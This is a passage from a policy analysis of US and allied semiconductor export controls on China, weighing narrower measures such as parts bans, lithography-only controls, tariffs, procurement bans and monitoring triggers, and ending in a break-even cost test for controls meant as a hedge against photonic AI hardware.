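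A countrywide rule would also come too late for the machines already in China. Even if no new scanners arrived, Chinese companies could move existing ones from mature-node fabs to advanced fabs. BIS could detect this only by visiting the fabs, which would require Beijing's permission.

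## Would narrower measures cost less, and when is the price worth paying?

Wider controls on new machines could cost toolmakers many billions of dollars a year, and they would leave China with the thousands of machines it already owns. Several narrower measures would cost less, but they protect against different risks. The choice depends on whether a government worries most about the AI chips China makes today, its growing share of mature chips, or new hardware that may never arrive.

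### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

Chinese toolmakers still buy many of their parts abroad. Most of the large toolmakers are on the Entity List, which restricts American suppliers but mostly not allied ones. McGuire told Congress that allied governments restrict only parts specially designed for tools they already control countrywide. Japan and the United States are the largest suppliers, and toolmakers often design their machines to take parts from competing vendors, so a Chinese company that loses an American part can often use a Japanese one instead. McGuire would close this gap by applying the foreign direct product rule to every Chinese toolmaker.

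The sales at stake are probably small. Chinese toolmakers sell roughly $11 billion of equipment a year at home. If purchased parts make up a quarter of the price and half of them come from abroad, foreign suppliers earn about $1.4 billion a year from selling these parts, about a twentieth of what the five big toolmakers earned from new 300 mm tools in China in 2024.

A ban on parts might even raise the big toolmakers' sales, because a fab that can't get an etcher from Naura may buy one from Lam or Tokyo Electron. It would also slow Chinese toolmaking, while a ban on tools would probably speed it up. But a parts ban wouldn't stop fabs from expanding with foreign machines, so it would do little to limit production of SMIC's 7 nm chips or mature chips. Its main value is that it would keep China dependent on foreign tools for longer, so a later ban on those tools would have more effect.

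The objection is that a ban on parts would help Chinese parts makers, just as a ban on tools helps Chinese toolmakers. A pump maker that now struggles to win orders from Naura would gain it as a customer, because Naura could no longer buy foreign pumps.

### Lithography alone

Before the first big equipment rule, the CSET paper *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, January 2021) compared three ways to slow China's construction of advanced fabs. Governments could control only lithography machines, only the other tools that China could not make for itself, or both.

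Controlling lithography alone was the simplest option, since a fab without scanners won't buy the rest of the production line. It also needed the cooperation of only two other governments, the Dutch and the Japanese. Khan treated controls on the other tools as a fallback in case the Dutch refused, because many of those tools work across process nodes and China was closer to making them.

Khan had two arguments for controlling both groups. First, if China lacked only scanners, it could spend billions a year on that one problem and import everything else. Second, the United States makes no advanced scanners, so with a ban on lithography alone it would be asking other countries to give up sales while American companies kept theirs. Controlling American tools as well would make the request easier to accept.

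The paper also compared four places to draw the line:

| Control tools for | Forecast Chinese market for them, 2021 | Cost of chips outside the threshold, against 5 nm | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | $9.6 billion | 25 times | Moderate, as China already had many such fabs |
| 28 nm and below | $7.5 billion | 13 times | High, at least in the near term |
| 16 nm and below | $1.1 billion | 5 times | High in the medium or long term |
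| 5 nm and below | None | Less than 2 times | Lasting, but perhaps too limited |

Moving the threshold from 16 nm to 28 nm put nearly seven times as many sales at risk. Moving it from 28 nm to 45 nm put another $2 billion in sales at risk and made the control less effective, because China could already make those chips in quantity. Proposals to control mature-node tools have the same problem today, and far more Chinese fabs are now operating.

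Some of the paper's judgements now look wrong. Its market forecasts look very low, since ASML's sales of immersion scanners alone came to about $6 billion in China in 2024. Khan thought diversion unlikely because there was no precedent for it in China, and expected controls at 16 nm to leave China struggling to keep the little capacity it had. SMIC went on to make 7 nm chips, but it used immersion scanners, which Khan wanted to ban and ASML kept shipping, so its success doesn't show whether the lithography option would have worked.

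### Why McGuire wants countrywide rules

McGuire objects to all narrow tool controls on the grounds that Chinese companies will find the gaps, such as unlisted subsidiaries and node-agnostic tools. But every advanced chip starts on a 300 mm wafer, so a countrywide ban on 300 mm tools would stop the growth of advanced production no matter who bought the tools.

McGuire also has a reason for accepting the effect on mature chips. Most fabs at 90 nm and below use 300 mm wafers, and in late 2025 a fab using only Chinese tools could probably have made 90 nm chips. A 300 mm rule would thus restrict roughly the chips that China still needed foreign machines to make. McGuire cites a forecast that China's share of world mature-chip production will rise from 34 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2027, and sees equipment controls as the only way to stall that growth.

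This is a good argument about gaps, but it doesn't compare the cost of closing each one. The 90 nm estimate is also out of date, because a Chinese company has since begun making immersion scanners and Naura's etchers run on a 14 nm line.

McGuire's own evidence suggests that the existing rules already hold back China's chipmaking considerably. China was two generations behind the leaders in advanced logic in 2019 and is now three behind. In late 2025, Huawei's best AI chip had about 20 percent of the processing power of the best American one. Based on Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans, it will have 4 percent of the processing power of Nvidia's best chip by the end of 2027. IAPS expects China to make only 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips as American companies in 2026. The case for wider controls therefore depends on how fast China's output would grow without them. McGuire expects it to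 grow a lot because China has bought so many scanners.

### Tariffs on Chinese chips

Tariffs would not affect toolmakers' sales and would put the cost on American chip buyers. The United States already charges 50 percent on Chinese semiconductors under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows it to tax imports in response to unfair foreign practices. After a second case, on China's attempts to dominate the chip industry, the US Trade Representative's *Notice of Action* (2025) added a tariff that started at 0 percent on 23 December 2025. The rate will rise on 23 June 2027, and the Trade Representative's office must announce the new rate at least 30 days earlier.

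So the combined rate under these two cases is still 50 percent, and nobody outside the government knows what it will be in July 2027. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?* notes that leaving the rate open lets President Trump adjust it as the trade truce with China runs out. The older tariff could change too. In October the Trade Representative kept the 2018 measures behind it in force during a four-year review but may still modify them, according to IANS's *US keeps China trade actions in place* (2026).

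Whether a tariff moves orders away from China depends on the price gap between Chinese chips and their competitors. If a Chinese chip costs 10 cents and a Taiwanese one 14, a 50 percent tariff raises the Chinese price to 15 cents, and the buyer switches. But if the Chinese company cuts its price to 8 cents, the chip costs 12 cents with the tariff and is still cheaper. The tariff would then have to exceed 75 percent to make the Taiwanese chip the cheaper one.

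The tariff's bigger weakness is that it covers 18 categories of chips, wafers and related materials, but not the products that contain them. A Chinese chip inside a Vietnamese washing machine enters the United States free of the tariff. American buyers also can't easily switch to domestic suppliers, since the United States makes only about 4 percent of the world's mature chips.

Broader tariffs may be coming. On 25 November 2026 the Trade Representative found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies burdens American commerce (USTR, 2026). The proposed rates include up to 20 percent on most Chinese goods and up to 35 percent on Vietnamese ones, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). None is in effect, and written comments are due by 5 January 2027. If the tariffs take effect, the rate on the washing machine would be the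 same whoever made its chips, so the manufacturer would have no reason to change suppliers.

These tariffs may not cover chips. The proposal for South Korea excludes them because they fall under Section 232, a separate law on imports and national security (안 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*). The proposal for China may also exclude them. A 25 percent tariff under Section 232 has applied since January, but only to a narrow range of advanced logic chips (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). The government has reserved the power to extend it to other chips and to chipmaking equipment, and a tariff on equipment would make American fabs more expensive to build. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government planned a broad chip tariff, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says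 Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, argues that the November proposals will hurt efforts to solve global overcapacity. The proposed tariffs would also fall on the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose help Washington needs on equipment controls. Kilcrease and Gertz, in *Public Comments 301 Investigation on Structural Excess Capacity*, recommended concentrating the tariffs on China and signing binding agreements with partners, using mature chips as their example. The American market alone probably isn't large enough to justify new investment in non-Chinese fabs, but a combined market with these partners might be.

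### Bans on government purchases

A government can refuse to buy Chinese chips even if private companies still do. A defence law passed in December 2022 will bar American federal agencies from buying many electronic products that contain SMIC, CXMT or YMTC chips, starting in December 2027. The House's 2027 defence bill would go further on silicon carbide, a material used in power chips, by barring the Pentagon from buying non-commercial silicon carbide chips made in China, according to Ripon Advance.

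This measure protects military equipment from tampering and from a cut in supply. Silicon carbide is a sensible target because a 300 mm rule on tools would miss it, since manufacturers mostly use smaller wafers. The toolmakers lose almost nothing, and taxpayers pay somewhat more for a small number of parts.

But governments buy too few chips to change what Chinese fabs build. A ban on government purchases of products that contain Chinese chips has a larger effect, because suppliers may remove those chips from their commercial products too. It is also harder to follow, because a company that sells the Pentagon a radio may not know who made a 5-cent chip in the radio's power supply.

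### Controls on finished photonic processors

If the aim is to keep China from using photonic processors for AI, the United States could restrict sales of the processors rather than the tools used to make them. This would cost almost nothing today because the technology is still mostly experimental.

Existing AI chip rules would not cover current optical processors. The 2023 rule multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number, and its main limit is 4,800. Nvidia's A100 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992. Lightmatter's processor scores 65.5 × 16, or 1,048. BIS wrote the rule for digital processors, so it would also have to explain how the formula applies to optical ones.

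The main fear behind the hedge is that China will build its own processors, and a ban on sales would not stop that. Khan's paper discusses a stronger version for chips in general, in which the United States uses the foreign direct product rule to stop fabs anywhere from making controlled chips for Chinese customers. TSMC complied when Washington did this to Huawei in 2020. The same rule could keep Chinese photonics companies from using foreign fabs, including for the 12 nm electronics that an optical processor may need. It would have less effect on designs that a Chinese 28 nm fab could make.

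### Monitoring with an agreed trigger

Governments could also watch the technology and agree in advance on what would lead to controls. Khan proposed a similar sequence for AI chips, in which sellers would first report who bought which types and how many, and governments would later restrict particular buyers if the reports justified it.

For photonics, suppliers of indium phosphide reactors, bonding machines and optical test equipment could report their sales to China. The trigger might be an independent test showing that an optical processor uses less energy than the best GPU on sale to run a standard language model, including the energy used by memory and converters. A second condition could be that a company has begun volume production at a mature node. The test has to be strict, because a trigger based on developers' own announcements would have been met several times between 2021 and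 2023.

If the trigger is published, Chinese fabs could also stockpile tools, as they did after 2022, whenever a photonic processor got close to the threshold. Keeping the trigger secret would avoid this, but toolmakers couldn't plan for it and allies would find it harder to agree.

Delaying a ban on ordinary tools gives up less than it seems to, because China already has enough of them for a large photonics industry and a ban would not take them away, whether it came today or in five years. Waiting is riskier for specialised tools, which China has in smaller numbers.

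### A break-even test

A control meant as a hedge is worth its price if

*p × V × e > C*

where *p* is the chance that the new hardware matters, *V* is the value of denying it to China, *e* is the share of that value the control secures, and *C* is the cost.

A cost of $50 billion over five years is close to the higher estimate for a ban on all new 300 mm tools, which would cost toolmakers $19 billion in sales a year. If they lose 50 cents of profit per dollar of lost sales, they lose $9.5 billion a year, or about $48 billion over five years. This estimate excludes the costs to chip buyers and of any Chinese retaliation.

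The chance needs some care, because several things have to happen within the life of the control. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that optical processors become competitive in time, a 50 percent chance that mature-node fabs can then make everything they need, and a 20 percent chance that the gain is large enough to change China's position in AI. Multiplied together, these give 2 percent. If the control secures 30 percent of the value, the break-even point is

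*V = $50 billion / (0.02 × 0.30) ≈ $8.3 trillion*

That is more than a quarter of what the American economy produces in a year. The next table changes the numbers one at a time, and then all at once:

| Case | Cost | Chance | Share secured | Value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 billion | 2% | 30% | $8.3 trillion |
| Hardware more likely | $50 billion | 10% | 30% | $1.7 trillion |
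| Hardware less likely | $50 billion | 0.5% | 30% | $33 trillion |
| Control more effective | $50 billion | 2% | 60% | $4.2 trillion |
| Control less effective | $50 billion | 2% | 5% | $50 trillion |
| Cheaper control | $10 billion | 2% | 30% | $1.7 trillion |
| Everything favourable | $10 billion | 10% | 60% | $170 billion |

Nobody can measure *V*. Someone who thinks a lead in AI will decide a war over Taiwan could reasonably put *V* in the tens of trillions, and for that person the starting case passes. However, *V* has to be the value of what the control achieves, so if a ban would only delay China by three years, *V* is the value of that delay.

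The evidence about *e* is stronger, and it is discouraging for photonics. China already has so many suitable machines that an *e* of 5 percent seems more realistic than 30 percent for a ban on ordinary tools. A control limited to lasers and assembly machines could secure a larger share and would cost far less than $50 billion.

The test also applies to waiting for a trigger before extending controls. Toolmakers then lose the $50 billion only if the trigger goes off. Suppose it always goes off when the hardware matters, and has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm when it doesn't. The expected cost is then 11.8 percent of $50 billion, or $5.9 billion. If stockpiling halved the share secured to 15 percent, the value needed would be about $2 trillion, a quarter of the figure for acting at once. Waiting remains the better choice unless stockpiling reduces the share to below about 3.5 percent.

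Khan suggested that governments give affected toolmakers research funding equal to the gross profit they lose. For the $50 billion case, this would be almost $10 billion a year, about 40 times BIS's budget. The test would work even if governments didn't pay, but the proposal would make the cost visible to the legislators who vote for the control.

### Adding the chips China already makes

The calculation is very different for advanced chips made with immersion scanners, because China already makes them and there is no 2 percent chance to multiply by. By the same method, a ban on immersion scanners alone would cost toolmakers about $4 billion over five years if they recovered three quarters of the sales, which seems likely while scanners are scarce. China already has so many scanners that the ban might secure only 10 percent of the value of denying it those chips, but even then the ban would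 be worth its cost if the full value exceeded $40 billion.

This benefit can be added to the hedge:

*(p × V × e) + B > C*

where *B* is the benefit against chips that China makes today. If *B* is $40 billion and the whole package costs $50 billion, the hedge has to cover only the last $10 billion, and the value needed falls from $8.3 trillion to $1.7 trillion.

But adding the two together can hide a part that isn't worth its cost. Much of *B* comes from the scanners, which account for only about $4 billion of the cost. Extending the ban to all 300 mm tools adds roughly $44 billion, which the extension's own benefits must justify. Some of those benefits would come from restricting the etching and deposition tools that multipatterning requires, and some from slower growth in Chinese mature chips. If those two benefits were worth $30 billion, the hedge would have to cover the other $14 billion,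 which again requires a value of more than $2 trillion.

### A hedge that wears out

The test so far treats *e* as fixed, but *e* falls as Chinese toolmakers improve. Suppose a control secures 30 percent of the value in its first year and that this share halves every three years. If the new hardware arrives after five years, the control secures about 9 percent, and the value needed is $26 trillion. If the ban itself speeds up Chinese toolmaking so that the share halves every two years, the control secures about 5 percent, and the value needed rises to $47 trillion.

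A ban on ordinary tools could therefore weaken over time and be least effective once photonic processors matter, after toolmakers had lost years of sales. If China had instead kept buying foreign etchers until then, a sudden ban would hurt it more, although it would also own more machines.

Which effect matters more depends on the tool. China can't yet make good scanners in quantity, so it depends on its stock of foreign ones, which grows with each year of sales. That favours an early ban. IAPS similarly finds that controls have worked best on machines that never reached China, above all EUV. Khan's rule was to control an item only if all the producing countries joined in and China couldn't make it. Chinese companies already make many cleaning and etching tools, so banning foreign ones early mostly gives those companies more customers.
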